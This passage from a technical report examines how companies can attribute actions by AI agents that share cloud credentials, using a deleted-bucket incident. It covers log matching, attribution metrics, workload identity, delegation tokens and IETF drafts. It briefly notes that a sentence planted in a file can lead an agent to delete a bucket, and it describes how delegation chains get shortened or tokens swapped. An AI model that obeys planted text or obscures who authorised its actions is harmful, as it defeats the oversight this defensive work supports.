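| Retries | Time window | 130 (236) | 1 (0.68) |
| Retries | Combined | 1,107 (1,107) | 1 (1) |

Matching events by trace identifier alone gave a single clear answer, but it typically found only 6% of a delegation's events for parallel work and 4% for retries. Trace identifiers link events by cause, and events carried out under the same authority can be causally unconnected. A typical delegation was split into 35 causally unconnected pieces in the parallel workflow and 55 in the retry workflow.

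The other two methods' excellent recall is less meaningful than it looks, because recall doesn't fall when a method includes somebody else's events. A method that put the whole day's log into one group would score a perfect 1 and be useless. Precision, the share of the found events that really belong to the delegation, would fall in that case, but it isn't among the measures. The ambiguity figures suggest that the two methods did often group different delegations' events together. These figures are hard to interpret exactly, because ambiguity as defined should depend only on the log, yet each method has its own figure.

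The sub-agent results are even less informative. The simulator gave each delegation in that workflow one connected trace, so the results don't cover cases where an agent fails to pass the trace ID to a sub-agent, which is probably the most common way to lose track of who was behind an action. The paper's text also disagrees with its table. The text attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace-only method, but the table lists it under the time window. The table is more believable, since connected traces should make matching easy for the trace-only method.

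The researchers chose the settings to stress the methods and don't present them as typical of real companies. But the test was too easy in one respect, because the combined method could use the names of the user and the agent instance, and the "agents-prod" log has neither.

For events that passed through the gateway, the delegation IDs gave one grouping and full recall. This result was guaranteed because the correct answers came from the gateway's own records. The simulation is therefore evidence about how the other methods fail, but it can't show how well a gateway would work in practice.

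### When matching does work

Matching logs is easy when few requests are running. If no other request was running while Ben's was, every call by "agents-prod" during that time was made for his request, unless someone was using a stolen credential.

If tasks arrive at random at a rate λ and each takes a time *T*, the chance that a given task overlaps with no other is e^(−2λ*T*). With ten fifteen-minute tasks in an eight-hour day, about 54% run alone; with forty, about 8% do. Matching may therefore work quite well when a team tries out its first agent, and the team may discover only later that it stopped working as the number of tasks grew.

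Ordinary software can tolerate far more overlap. *CrossTrace* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that receive a request and send out further requests to answer it. Its method pairs incoming and outgoing requests by the delay between them. It can estimate the average delay before pairing any requests, by subtracting the average time of the incoming requests from that of the outgoing ones. It then drops candidate pairs whose delay is more than four times the average, uses the clearest cases to estimate how the delays are distributed, and scores the remaining candidates against that distribution.

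Phan and colleagues tested this on a hotel-booking application by shifting the times of 10,000 separate requests so that they overlapped. With 250 to 500 requests in progress, the method paired 98% correctly. Above 1,000, it was about 90% accurate for one service and 88% for another, while choosing the nearest request became much less accurate. In about 60% of the errors, the method had scored the true partner lower than the one it chose, so better tuning would probably not help much.

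The company's tool server is this kind of program. It receives a "delete bucket" request and sends a DeleteBucket call to AWS moments later. The investigator should be able to match the two quite reliably by their timing, but the tool request has no run number and came from one of two clean-up instances that the server can't tell apart.

Matching across the agents themselves is much harder. The method requires advance knowledge of which calls a request triggers and in what order, but an agent decides that as it goes along. Longer delays also let in more candidate matches, which is why Phan and colleagues got slightly worse results for a service with a delay of more than ten milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, according to Nian and colleagues. Even a correct match would establish only a causal link between the request and the call.

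Knowing what the work involved makes it easier to match logs. Researchers in process mining, which reconstructs business processes from logs, have long dealt with events that lack a case identifier such as an order number. *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization* (2022) explains that knowing what the data mean makes assigning events to cases less random. In the deleted-bucket case, any copying must have been for Ben, because Ana asked for none. But *Resolving Uncertain Case Identifiers in Interaction Logs* (2022) points out that some earlier methods are very limited when a process contains loops, which an agent that keeps retrying produces all the time. The paper offers a method designed to cope with loops, though for logs of people using software.

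Log matching is most promising for rare actions. The bucket disappeared once, so only one successful call can have deleted it. If each agent kept its own log of tool calls, and only the second clean-up instance had a successful "delete bucket" entry for "finance-exports", the investigator could identify that instance without any timing analysis. If no agent had such an entry, a stolen credential would become a serious possibility. It would be harder to tell whether Ana or Ben was behind the deletion, because the clean-up instances accept work from people and from other agents.

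An auditor can also recover some information from text when the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues developed a technique that puts a faint statistical signal in each agent's word choices, which an auditor with the right key can detect later. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. It might show that the migration agent wrote the instruction to empty the bucket. But it can't attribute the DeleteBucket call, which contains no prose, and the company would have had to set up the technique before the incident.

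### Measuring how far back a log leads

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a system's records support attribution. Both start from the true chain of responsibility behind an action, which runs from the program that carried it out back to the person who requested it. An auditor follows the chain back from the program and stops at the first member that the records don't identify.

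If action *i* has a true chain of length *dᵢ*, and the records lead back through *rᵢ* of its members, then for *N* relevant actions:

- **Attribution Completeness** = (number of actions with *rᵢ* = *dᵢ*) / *N*
- **Attribution Chain Depth** = (*r₁* + *r₂* + … + *r_N*) / *N*

Suppose the migration agent did pass the last step to the second clean-up instance, which deleted the bucket. The chain is then tool server, second clean-up instance, migration agent, Ben, so its length is 4. The AWS records lead to the tool server and no further. For this one action, Attribution Completeness is 0/1 = 0 and Attribution Chain Depth is 1. Other records would change the scores as follows:

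| Members of the chain that the records identify | Completeness | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | 0 | 1 |
| Tool server and Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Tool server and clean-up instance | 0 | 2 |
| Tool server, clean-up instance and migration agent | 0 | 3 |
| All four | 1 | 4 |

Adding Ben's name alone doesn't raise either score, because the chain is still broken at the clean-up instance. This is harsh, since the name would answer the investigator's first question, but there is a case for it. A record with Ben's name and none of the steps in between doesn't show how his request led to this call, and it would be hard to defend if he disputed it.

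The scores for all six events are the same. If events 1 to 3 were Ana's, through the first clean-up instance, their chains have three members, and the chains for Ben's three events have four. Every record leads to the tool server, so completeness is 0/6 = 0 and depth is 6/6 = 1. A complete record would have a depth of (3 × 3 + 3 × 4)/6 = 3.5. Depth can therefore be compared between two logs of the same system, but not easily between systems, because a company with longer chains can have a higher depth and still know less about who asked. Depth also depends on what the auditor counts, since including the chat application would add a member to every chain.

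Even a chain that gets full marks and runs all the way back to Ben doesn't identify the task. Carla appears in it only if the auditor counts an approval as a step, which Nian and colleagues allow for.

Nobody can calculate either measure for a real incident from the log alone, because the calculation needs the true chain, which the investigator is still trying to find. The measures are more useful in a drill. The company can have Ana and Ben make harmless requests at the same time, note which agents handle them, and then ask someone who wasn't told the answers to trace each call back from the logs.

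## Giving each agent its own identity

The most direct remedy for a shared identity is to give each agent its own. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* lists sharing one service account among several agents as an anti-pattern, because investigators then struggle to attribute an action to one agent. It also advises companies not to let agents use people's accounts, and rates the risk of ignoring its advice as high.

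Many companies don't give each agent its own identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 21.9% of organizations treated agents as independent identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. In a post titled *Why Your AI Agent Has an Identity Problem* (2026), the database company Cockroach Labs describes a team whose customer support agent had run for three months under a service account that could read the entire customer database. A routine security review found the excessive access, but the team couldn't establish which records the agent had read because the logs described only the account.

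### How a program proves what it is

Creating a separate role for each agent takes minutes, but making sure that only the right program can use each role is harder. A company could store a different key for each agent, but agents leak keys in ways that older software didn't. Allam (2026), in *How OIDC workload identity works*, points out that an agent may print its environment settings while debugging. Any key in those settings then enters the agent's context, goes to the company that provides the model, and ends up in the session's logs.

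A workload is a running program, container or service. With workload identity, the platform it runs on confirms its identity, so it doesn't need a stored key. Lee (2026) notes that a new process can't show a credential it doesn't have yet. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard from 2016, solves this problem with attestation, a check of facts that the platform can observe about the program.

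Suppose the company runs its agents on Kubernetes and uses SPIRE, the standard's best-known implementation. The second clean-up instance would get its identity as follows:

1. SPIRE runs a small helper process on every machine. (SPIRE's name for it is "agent", though no AI is involved.) The helper first proves which machine it is on, using a document that AWS signs for each virtual machine.
2. The clean-up instance connects to the helper over a local channel and asks for an identity. It presents no password or key.
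3. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end of the channel. It then asks Kubernetes about the pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program, and learns the pod's namespace, service account and container image.
4. SPIRE compares these facts with rules that administrators have registered. One rule might give any pod with the service account "clean-up" in the namespace "agents" the name `spiffe://acme.example/agents/clean-up`.
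5. SPIRE's server issues a short-lived credential containing that name, which the helper passes to the instance.
6. The instance presents the credential to a service, which checks the server's signature and can write the name in its log.

The credential can be a certificate or a signed token. A certificate comes with a private key, which the program proves it holds without sending it, so a thief can't use a copied certificate without the key. A signed token is a bearer token, meaning anyone who has it can use it, so issuers usually let it expire within minutes. Either form helps with the investigator's fifth question. The contractor who copied credentials from a configuration file in the morning would have found no permanent key there, and a short-lived token would have expired long before 14:07.

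SPIFFE can only attest to what its rules check. Anyone allowed to start a pod in the "agents" namespace under the "clean-up" service account can get the clean-up agent's name for their own program, so the company has to guard that permission as carefully as a key. Otsuka and colleagues also note that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". If a sentence planted in a file causes the clean-up agent to delete a bucket, the agent's certificate is still valid.

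This method works poorly on laptops, where a coding agent runs under the engineer's own account and the operating system treats it like any of the engineer's other programs. Many coding agents use a setting to identify themselves to the tools they launch, and Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, uses this to get an agent's session ID into CloudTrail. However, other programs on the laptop could imitate that setting.

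Despite these limits, the industry is settling on SPIFFE as a base. In their April report, Otsuka and colleagues rated it the most mature option for authenticating agents. They described a broader proposal, AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), as an individual draft with unfinished security sections. According to SPIFFE's *Community Day 2026* (2026), a working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards, had adopted AIMS by October, and SPIFFE is a critical part of the model.

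### Getting the identity into the cloud log

Giving an agent a SPIFFE name doesn't put that name in CloudTrail. The agent must sign calls such as DeleteBucket with AWS credentials, so it first has to exchange its certificate for them. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* describes doing this through IAM Roles Anywhere, an AWS service that accepts SPIFFE certificates and returns temporary credentials for a role. If the company had all three agents exchange their certificates for credentials to the role "agents-prod", the log would name "agents-prod" again. By default, the session name would be the certificate's serial number, which differs between instances, but an investigator could use it only if the company had kept a list of the certificates it issued.

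The tool server is a further obstacle. In the deleted-bucket incident, it obtained the AWS credentials itself, so the agents never authenticated to AWS. For the AWS log to show separate names, the company would have to make each agent authenticate to the tool server and make the tool server use a different role for each agent. Without the second change, the agents' names would appear only in the tool server's own log. AgentCore's gateway has a similar limitation. According to AWS, each gateway runs under one role of its own, so two agents that reach an AWS service through the same gateway can look alike in the record of the resulting call.

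### How finely to divide identities

"Each agent" can mean a product, a deployment, a running copy or a sub-agent that a copy starts for one job. The choice determines which actors can be told apart in the log and how many identities a company has to manage. The counts below are for an invented company with ten agent products, six deployments of each product and five running copies of each deployment. The company replaces the copies daily, and each copy delegates 20 jobs a day to sub-agents.

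| Level | What the log could show for the deletion | Number of identities |
|---|---|---|
| Agent product | The clean-up agent | 10 |
| Deployment | The finance team's clean-up agent | 60 |
| Running instance | Clean-up instance 2 | 300 at a time, about 110,000 a year |
| Sub-agent | The sub-agent to which migration run 88 gave the job of emptying the bucket | 6,000 a day, about 2.2 million a year |

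**Agent product.** AWS recommends roughly this level, with a dedicated role for each type of agent and a name such as "agent-role-clean-up". It also suggests tagging the roles as belonging to agents, but CloudTrail shows such tags mainly for management calls made with session tags, so AWS advises searching by role name first. Ten roles are easy to manage, and the company deletes one when it retires the product. The weak point is permissions, because one role has to cover everything the product does anywhere. A clean-up agent under test may therefore be able to delete production files. In the deleted-bucket incident, a role per product would distinguish the migration agent from the clean-up agent, but not the two clean-up instances from each other.

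**Deployment.** A deployment is one installation of an agent for a particular team or environment. Its permissions can be much narrower. For example, the finance team's clean-up agent needs access only to that team's storage. There are more policies to write, but most are variations on a template. If someone removes a deployment but forgets to delete its role, the role keeps its permissions and nobody monitors it. Software that creates the agent and its role together can also delete them together.

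**Running instance.** Identity at this level separates the two clean-up instances. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of an agent without anyone enrolling each one. That holds only if the naming rule includes something unique to each copy. The rule in the SPIFFE example gives both clean-up instances the same name, so the company would have to add the pod's ID to tell them apart. *AWS Identity Document*, from the SPIFFE software vendor SPIRL, includes an example that builds the name from the AWS account, the region and the virtual machine's ID. That rule would give agents on different machines different names, but agents on the same machine would share one.

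The company can grant permissions to every name that begins with "agents/clean-up", because writing 300 separate policies and replacing them every day would be impractical. The log still records each full name. The credentials need no cleanup because they expire, but the company has to keep a record of which configuration each pod ran and when it started, so that someone reading the log months later can tell what a pod ID refers to.

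**Sub-agent.** An identity issued for a single job can be traced back to the agent that assigned the job. When a parent agent directly assumes a sub-agent's role, AWS recommends including the parent's identifier in the session name. Agents that call each other through AWS's managed runtime have independent role sessions with no such link, so AWS advises passing a correlation identifier in their messages. Permissions need the most care at this level because a sub-agent that inherits all of its parent's permissions may have far more access than its job requires. Cockroach Labs recommends narrowing permissions at every handover.

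Many sub-agents are part of the parent's program. The parent may run them as extra conversations with a language model inside its own process. SPIRE's helper then finds one process and issues one name for all of them. The parent could label each sub-agent's calls, but the labels would be only as reliable as the parent.

A team can give many agents their own identities without having many secrets to manage, so one of the reasons for sharing identities doesn't always apply. InfoQ's *Eliminating Long-Lived Credentials in GCP with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) draws on a migration of more than 120 Google Cloud projects. It contrasts keys, which someone has to manage for as long as they exist, with trust relationships, which a team configures once. However, some services accept only an API key, so the problem of the Postman agent with its 16 credentials remains for those services.

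### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives agents a distinct type of identity. A developer creates a blueprint for a kind of agent and then creates agent identities from it, so a company can choose whether an identity represents a deployment or something smaller.

The agent identities have no passwords or keys of their own. The blueprint holds the credential, and the software that runs the agents uses that credential to obtain a token for a particular agent identity. A company with fifty agents from one blueprint therefore has only one credential to protect. But someone who stole it could obtain tokens for any of the fifty, and the thief's actions would appear in the log under whichever agent they picked.

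Entra also calls for a sponsor, a named person or group accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions such as whether to keep it running. An owner, who may be someone else, handles technical upkeep. During an incident, the investigator can call the sponsor to explain the agent or have it switched off. But the sponsor isn't the requester, and a hasty reader could mistake one for the other. If a manager named Dana sponsored the clean-up agent, the investigator would find Dana's name in Entra, even though she may never have heard of Ben's migration.

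Entra's sign-in logs mark agents' sign-ins, so administrators can filter for them. A sign-in entry shows that an agent obtained a token, but an investigator needs the log of the service that received the token, such as Azure's activity log, to find out what the agent did with it.

Google Cloud builds its agent identities on SPIFFE. An agent on Google's managed runtime can have one instead of a service account, and the identity lasts as long as the agent's deployment. Nobody can create a downloadable key for it, and other accounts can't impersonate it, which removes two of the ways someone else's actions get attributed to a service account. Administrators grant permissions directly to the agent.

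The name Google assigns contains the deployed agent's ID but nothing about the running copy. If the company had deployed the clean-up agent once and the runtime had started two copies, the name alone would not show which copy deleted a file.

### Amazon's two systems

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore can run agents as well as pass on their tool calls, and it has had an identity service since 2025. AWS's *Provide identity and credential management for agent applications with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the service implements agent identities as workload identities. AWS creates one automatically when a company deploys an agent on AgentCore's runtime, and developers can create them manually for agents that run elsewhere. Each AWS account has a single directory of these identities, which at least gives an investigator a list of registered agents to start from.

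The identity belongs to the deployment. AWS's deployment templates make it a property of the runtime resource, so copies started from that resource presumably share it. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes it as staying the same whether the agent uses an AWS role, a token for an outside service or an API key. This makes it easier to connect one agent's records across services, but it doesn't help distinguish between copies that share the identity.

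AgentCore agents also have an execution role, an ordinary AWS role that the runtime uses to call AWS services. The workload identity serves mainly to obtain tokens, including ones that name both the agent and its user. A call to delete a bucket goes out under the execution role, so if a company registers three workload identities but runs all three agents under one execution role, every deletion will show the same role name. The company also needs to give each agent its own execution role. If it wants CloudTrail to log operations on the runtime, the gateway and the agents' memory, it has to turn on data events for AgentCore.

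Separate roles are of little use if an agent can assume an engineer's role. AWS recommends an organization-wide rule that forbids any identity tagged as an agent from assuming a role tagged as a human operator's, so that a mistake in one role's settings isn't enough to let an agent act under a human's role.

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a more general system called IAM for agents. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is the AWS service that manages roles and permissions. A day later, KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reported that every agent and sub-agent would get a verifiable identity with its own credentials, but that AWS had not yet explained how this would work. AWS has since published documentation and offers the system as a free preview in its commercial regions.

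*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the mechanism, which closely resembles the SPIFFE steps above. Administrators write identity templates. AWS's Security Token Service, which also issues the temporary credentials for roles, compares a template with the actual properties of the program's runtime environment and then issues a SPIFFE credential. Tokens last at most an hour. Certificates last 12 hours by default, and administrators can shorten this to as little as one hour. The preview supports AWS's managed Kubernetes service and AgentCore's runtime and gateway. A company with many AWS accounts can manage the identities centrally, and their resource names then include the organization's ID, which should help in investigations that cross accounts.

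AWS now does the attesting and issuing that a company would otherwise have to set up with SPIRE. KBY Technologies cautions that an agent running under a broad role can do everything the role allows, "whatever label its identity carries". The new identity helps an investigator attribute an action only if it appears in the record of the call. A company trying the preview can check this in a few minutes by having two copies of an agent each make a harmless call and comparing the CloudTrail records.

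### Which agent, but not who asked

If the company had given every running instance its own identity and the tool server had passed that identity on, the record of the deletion would name clean-up instance 2. This would answer the second question, which agent instance acted, and tie the credential to a single instance. It would rule out both Ana's instance and the migration agent as callers.

The record still doesn't contain Ben's name. An investigator might identify him by matching logs again, this time with fewer candidates, to see who had given instance 2 work that afternoon. If only the migration agent had, the inference would be a good one.

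The inference fails when an instance handles many people's requests at once. If instance 2 had served two hundred employees and worked on thirty requests at once, its name would appear on all the resulting calls, and "clean-up instance 2" would identify the requester no better than "agents-prod". The record also would not identify the task or show whether Carla's approval covered the deletion.

A separate identity for each agent does show who asked for an action when the agent has only one possible requester. AWS distinguishes agents that act for a user from those that a schedule, an event, an alarm or another agent starts. If only a nightly schedule can start an agent, the agent's name is enough to identify the schedule and the person who set it up.

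A fixed agent identity causes the same problem for permissions as for attribution. KBY Technologies quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". An agent with a fixed identity that works for both Ana and Ben can follow this principle only if its permissions are limited to actions that both are allowed to take. Otherwise, one of them can use the agent to do something only the other is allowed to do.

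A company could create an identity for every pairing of agent and requester. Three agents and 200 employees would require 600 identities. Investigators could then use the log to tell Ana's deletions from Ben's, but not to tell one of Ben's migrations from another. Cockroach Labs recommends a narrower identity, created for each agent session, limited to the current task and expiring when the session ends. If each session serves one person and one task, an investigator can identify the person and the task by looking up the session in the issuer's records.

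This works only if the issuer learns who requested the work when it creates the identity. If the migration agent had requested a new identity when it handed over the job, the issuer could have recorded the agent's request. But it could not have reliably determined that the work was for Ben, because his token never left the chat application.

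## Tokens that name both the person and the agent

The chat application kept the token containing Ben's name, so his name went no further. The migration agent needed a new token, rather than Ben's own, that had a narrow purpose and named both Ben and the agent. The usual way to get one builds on OAuth, the standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf without learning the person's password.

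### Impersonation and delegation

With impersonation, the agent gets a token that names only Ben, so the service that receives it identifies the caller as Ben. With delegation, the token names both Ben, whose authority is being used, and the agent, which is using it.

The distinction comes from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. It defines an impersonator as indistinguishable from the person within the rights the token covers. The issuer can still limit those rights, for instance to one service or a single use, and its own records may show that an agent asked for the token. Impersonation is convenient because a service built for human users can accept such a token without changes. But the service's log would show Ben deleting the bucket.

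For this reason, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard. It finds that OAuth already works well when an agent stays within one organization's systems and the user is present. OAuth may fall short when the agent crosses into other organizations, works long after the request or serves several people at once. In the deleted-bucket incident, the agent was working long after the request and serving several people.

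### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose the chat application gives the migration agent a token for Ben that works only at the company's login service. When the agent is ready to hand over the last step, it asks the login service to exchange that token for a new one. Leaving out the fields for token formats, it sends:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `grant_type` | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
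| `subject_token` | The token for Ben |
| `actor_token` | The agent's own token, such as a signed SPIFFE token |
| `audience` | The recipient of the new token, here clean-up instance 2 |
| `scope` | The permissions the agent wants, here deletion in storage |

The login service has to validate both tokens. Under the standard, the checks depend on the type of token, but they normally cover the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient. The login service can also require the agent to authenticate separately. Jones and colleagues leave this choice to each deployment, but warn that without this step, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

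Ben's token may contain a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for him. If the claim names the migration agent, the login service can refuse an exchange by any other agent. The service then applies the company's rules on which agents may get which permissions.

If the login service accepts the request, it returns the new token and usually its lifetime in seconds. It must also include the token's scope if that differs from what the agent requested. If the service rejects the request, it returns an error.

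The exchange doesn't cancel the old token or tie the new one to it. If the company disabled Ben's account at 14:00, a token the agent obtained at 13:59 could keep working until it expired, unless the company had built its own way to pass on the cancellation.

### Ben's request after three agents

To see what happens over a longer chain, suppose clean-up instance 2 gave the deletion to a sub-agent of its own, worker 5. Each agent exchanges the token it received for one meant for the next recipient, and the login service adds that agent's name:

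| Agent making the exchange | Recipient of the new token | Actors in the new token, latest first |
|---|---|---|
| Migration agent | Clean-up instance 2 | migration |
| Clean-up instance 2 | Worker 5 | clean-up-2, migration |
| Worker 5 | Tool server | worker-5, clean-up-2, migration |

Once decoded, the token that reaches the tool server looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.acme.example",
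  "aud": "tool-server",
  "iat": 1794319625,
  "exp": 1794319685,
  "jti": "tok-7f3a",
  "sub": "ben@acme.example",
  "scope": "storage.delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "worker-5",
    "act": {
      "sub": "clean-up-2",
      "act": {
        "sub": "migration"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The subject claim, `sub`, still identifies Ben. The outermost `act` (actor) claim identifies the current actor, worker 5, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. The login service issued the token (`iat`) at 14:07:05, and it expires (`exp`) a minute later. The `jti` is the token's ID.

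An investigator with this token would know who asked and which instance acted, since the names refer to running instances. The ID would also help identify the credential the caller used. The standard defines no claim for the task or Carla's approval, though a company can add its own.

The list of earlier actors also contains little detail. Jones and colleagues restrict the `act` claim to information that identifies the actor, so the token doesn't show when the migration agent handed over the work or what permissions it had at the time.

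The scope, "storage.delete", is some program's interpretation of a sentence Ben typed. South contrasts a button click, a clear and auditable grant of intent, with free text, from which an agent must infer how much authority the user meant to give. Here the program chose a permission that covered deleting the bucket as well as emptying it. The token would prove that the deletion was within the authority issued in Ben's name, but not that Ben had asked for it.

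### How far to trust the earlier actors

Under the standard, a service may base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The tool server may therefore reject a call because of Ben or worker 5, but not because the migration agent is listed as an earlier actor.

An investigator can still use the earlier names as evidence, because this rule only covers decisions about whether to allow an action. The login service signs the whole token, so an agent can't remove a name without breaking the signature. But the migration agent and clean-up instance 2 haven't signed anything in it, so the investigator is relying on the login service to have named them correctly.

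That is fairly good evidence if one login service handled all three exchanges, because the service checked each agent's own token at the time. The evidence is weaker if the work began in another company, because the login service would then have copied the earlier names from that company's token and couldn't verify them.

### How the chain breaks

An agent can shorten the chain by leaving out the optional `actor_token`. An appendix to the standard states that delegation is impossible without it, so the new token would name only Ben. The standard isn't entirely consistent on this, since in its example of nested actors a service exchanges only the token it received, and the issuer records that it did so. The issuer also decides whether to name an actor at all. A company should therefore test what its own login service does when the `actor_token` is missing.

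Agents can also skip an exchange. If clean-up instance 2 obtained a token for the tool server and handed it to worker 5, worker 5's calls would appear under the name of clean-up instance 2. If the migration agent passed on the token for Ben that it got from the chat application, and clean-up instance 2 exchanged that token, the migration agent would be missing from the chain. A `may_act` claim naming only the migration agent would block the second shortcut, provided the login service checked the claim.

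A more worrying error is an intact chain with the wrong person at the top. An instance that works for both Ana and Ben holds a token for each. If it attaches Ana's token to Ben's work, all the signatures are valid, but the log lists Ana instead of Ben. The safest design has ordinary software keep each token with its task, so the language model never chooses between tokens.

If the instance lists a bucket once for both requests, neither token is right, but the instance has to use one of them because `sub` identifies a single subject. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents that serve a group of people with different permissions in a shared context.

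The whole delegation chain is lost when one hop doesn't use OAuth. An API key doesn't carry Ben's name or anyone else's. Engineers discussed a possible auditing standard on an IETF mailing list in May 2026, and Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked for guidance on how delegation chains should work when a hop uses cookies or API keys.

The connection between a tool server and the service behind it is especially weak. South wrote in October 2025 that MCP hadn't fully standardized how the server authenticates to that service, and that companies often built their own solutions. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an MCP tool call also contains no verifiable reference to the consent or the chain of principals that justified it.

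### Signed hops and transaction tokens

Tying each token to a private key is a partial remedy. Otsuka and colleagues describe two versions, the existing DPoP standard and the "proof tokens" in the AIMS proposal. In both, the agent signs every request with its key, and the signature covers details such as the address of the service. Worker 5 couldn't use clean-up instance 2's token unless it also had that instance's key. This makes the current actor's name much more reliable, but adds no evidence about earlier actors.

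For that, each agent would have to sign its own handover. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. The login service signs a statement that Ben authorizes the migration agent to delete files in "finance-exports".
2. The migration agent signs a statement passing this permission, or a narrower one, to clean-up instance 2. The statement includes a fingerprint of the login service's statement.
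3. Clean-up instance 2 does the same for worker 5, with a fingerprint of the migration agent's statement.
4. The tool server checks every signature, checks that each signer is the party named in the statement before, and checks that the permission never grew.

If someone removed the migration agent's statement, the next fingerprint would match nothing. Otsuka and colleagues suggest going further by having each agent commit to both its upstream principal and its downstream delegate. An agent that had signed for the work it received couldn't easily deny accepting it.

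The last check in step 4 is hard because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, services have no shared vocabulary for permissions. A program may be unable to tell whether "storage.delete" at one service is broader than "bucket.write" at another. A signature, like a certificate, also remains valid even when a planted sentence has misled the agent.

The OAuth working group has been developing transaction tokens. When a request enters a company's systems, a central service issues a short-lived signed token with a transaction ID, the user and details of the request. Each internal service passes on the same token and cannot change its contents. This protects Ben's name from being swapped or dropped, and the transaction ID would help identify which task the call belonged to.

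In its basic form, though, a token passed along unchanged doesn't list the agents it passed through. It is also meant for use only inside one organization's systems. It lasts minutes at most, and Ben's migration took more than half an hour, so the company would have to replace the token during the task and keep the same task number throughout.

### Proof at the third or fourth hop

Otsuka and colleagues concluded in their April 2026 report that no deployed protocol could cryptographically prove which person had authorized which agent to take which action at the third or fourth hop of a delegation. In the longer version of Ben's chain, worker 5 is at the third hop and the tool server at the fourth.

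Otsuka and colleagues understate what OAuth offers when they write that it lacks multi-hop chaining, since the nested `act` claim can hold any number of actors. But `act` records what the issuer knew, without proof from the earlier agents, and a scope like "storage.delete" doesn't identify a specific action. Their conclusion holds if "prove" means that somebody outside the company could verify every handover, though a company that trusts its own login service may accept less.

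Several later proposals address parts of the problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), published two days after the report, observes that existing standards supply the `act` claim but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token, including transaction tokens. The draft would provide one. It would also classify actors, so that a service could tell an AI agent from other software. Different companies' systems could then read each other's chains more easily, but the receiver still wouldn't get a signature from each agent.

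*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft whose co-authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, focuses on the agent's own identity. The platform that hosts an agent signs a statement naming it, and an outside service that trusts the platform can issue the agent a token without an administrator registering the agent first. The platform never reuses an agent's identifier, so an identifier in an old log refers to only one agent. The draft leaves acting for a user out of scope but is meant to work alongside delegation schemes.

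AIMS comes closer. Otsuka and colleagues describe it as a proposal that ties an agent's credentials to a human or organizational owner and is meant to provide an auditable chain back to a person. But the owner may not be the requester, just as Dana wasn't the requester when she sponsored the clean-up agent. None of these proposals had become a finished standard by early December 2026, so the gap that Otsuka and colleagues identified remained open.

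### The state of the IETF work

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and an individual draft has no formal standing. A working group that adopts a draft agrees to develop it, but the text may still change a great deal. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the OAuth group held a series of online meetings in September on whether its old assumptions still hold when software agents act with less human involvement. More were planned for October. Flanagan cautions that discussion in the group doesn't mean acceptance.

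This field has so many proposals that even specialists can confuse them. Flanagan points out in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) that two independent proposals for agent authorization are both called AAuth.

| Document | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Proposed Standard | 2020 |
| Transaction Tokens | OAuth working group draft | Not yet an RFC in April 2026 |
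| AIMS | Draft of the WIMSE working group, which covers workload identity | Adopted by October 2026 |
| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | Individual draft, first version | 30 April 2026, due to expire on 1 November |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Individual draft, third version | 2026 |
| AAuth (Hardt) | Individual draft, now also an input to OpenID Foundation work | Under discussion in December 2026 |
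| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | Individual draft extending OAuth | Under discussion in December 2026 |
| Agent Auditing Architecture | Individual draft, informational | 18 May 2026 (first version) |

The effort closest to the investigator's problem is *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, in which Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session to form a working group on auditing agents. The group would define a common format for audit records and a way to pass audit information between services, possibly in a web request's header or in OAuth tokens. The accompanying draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to let an auditor reconstruct the full chain from the user's intent to the agents' actions, even if the delegation changes along the way.

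In the email thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, Thomas Fossati objected that the new work seemed to overlap a good deal with WIMSE and OAuth. Mirja Kühlewind's request lists both as overlapping technologies, and she and Henk Birkholz told the OAuth group in a message that the new work would probably depend on the group's delegation work. The work does overlap, but OAuth and WIMSE mostly define what an agent presents to a service. An investigator also needs to know what the service should record, and a common record format would help with that.

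The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July. AUDIT returned as an exploratory session at IETF 127, in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. Such a session can test whether there is enough support for a working group, but it can't adopt a standard. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and included half an hour of open discussion of the group's scope and charter. One of the three use cases was enterprise cloud provisioning, which is close to what the company in the deleted-bucket incident does.

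### What an agent's identity reveals about a person

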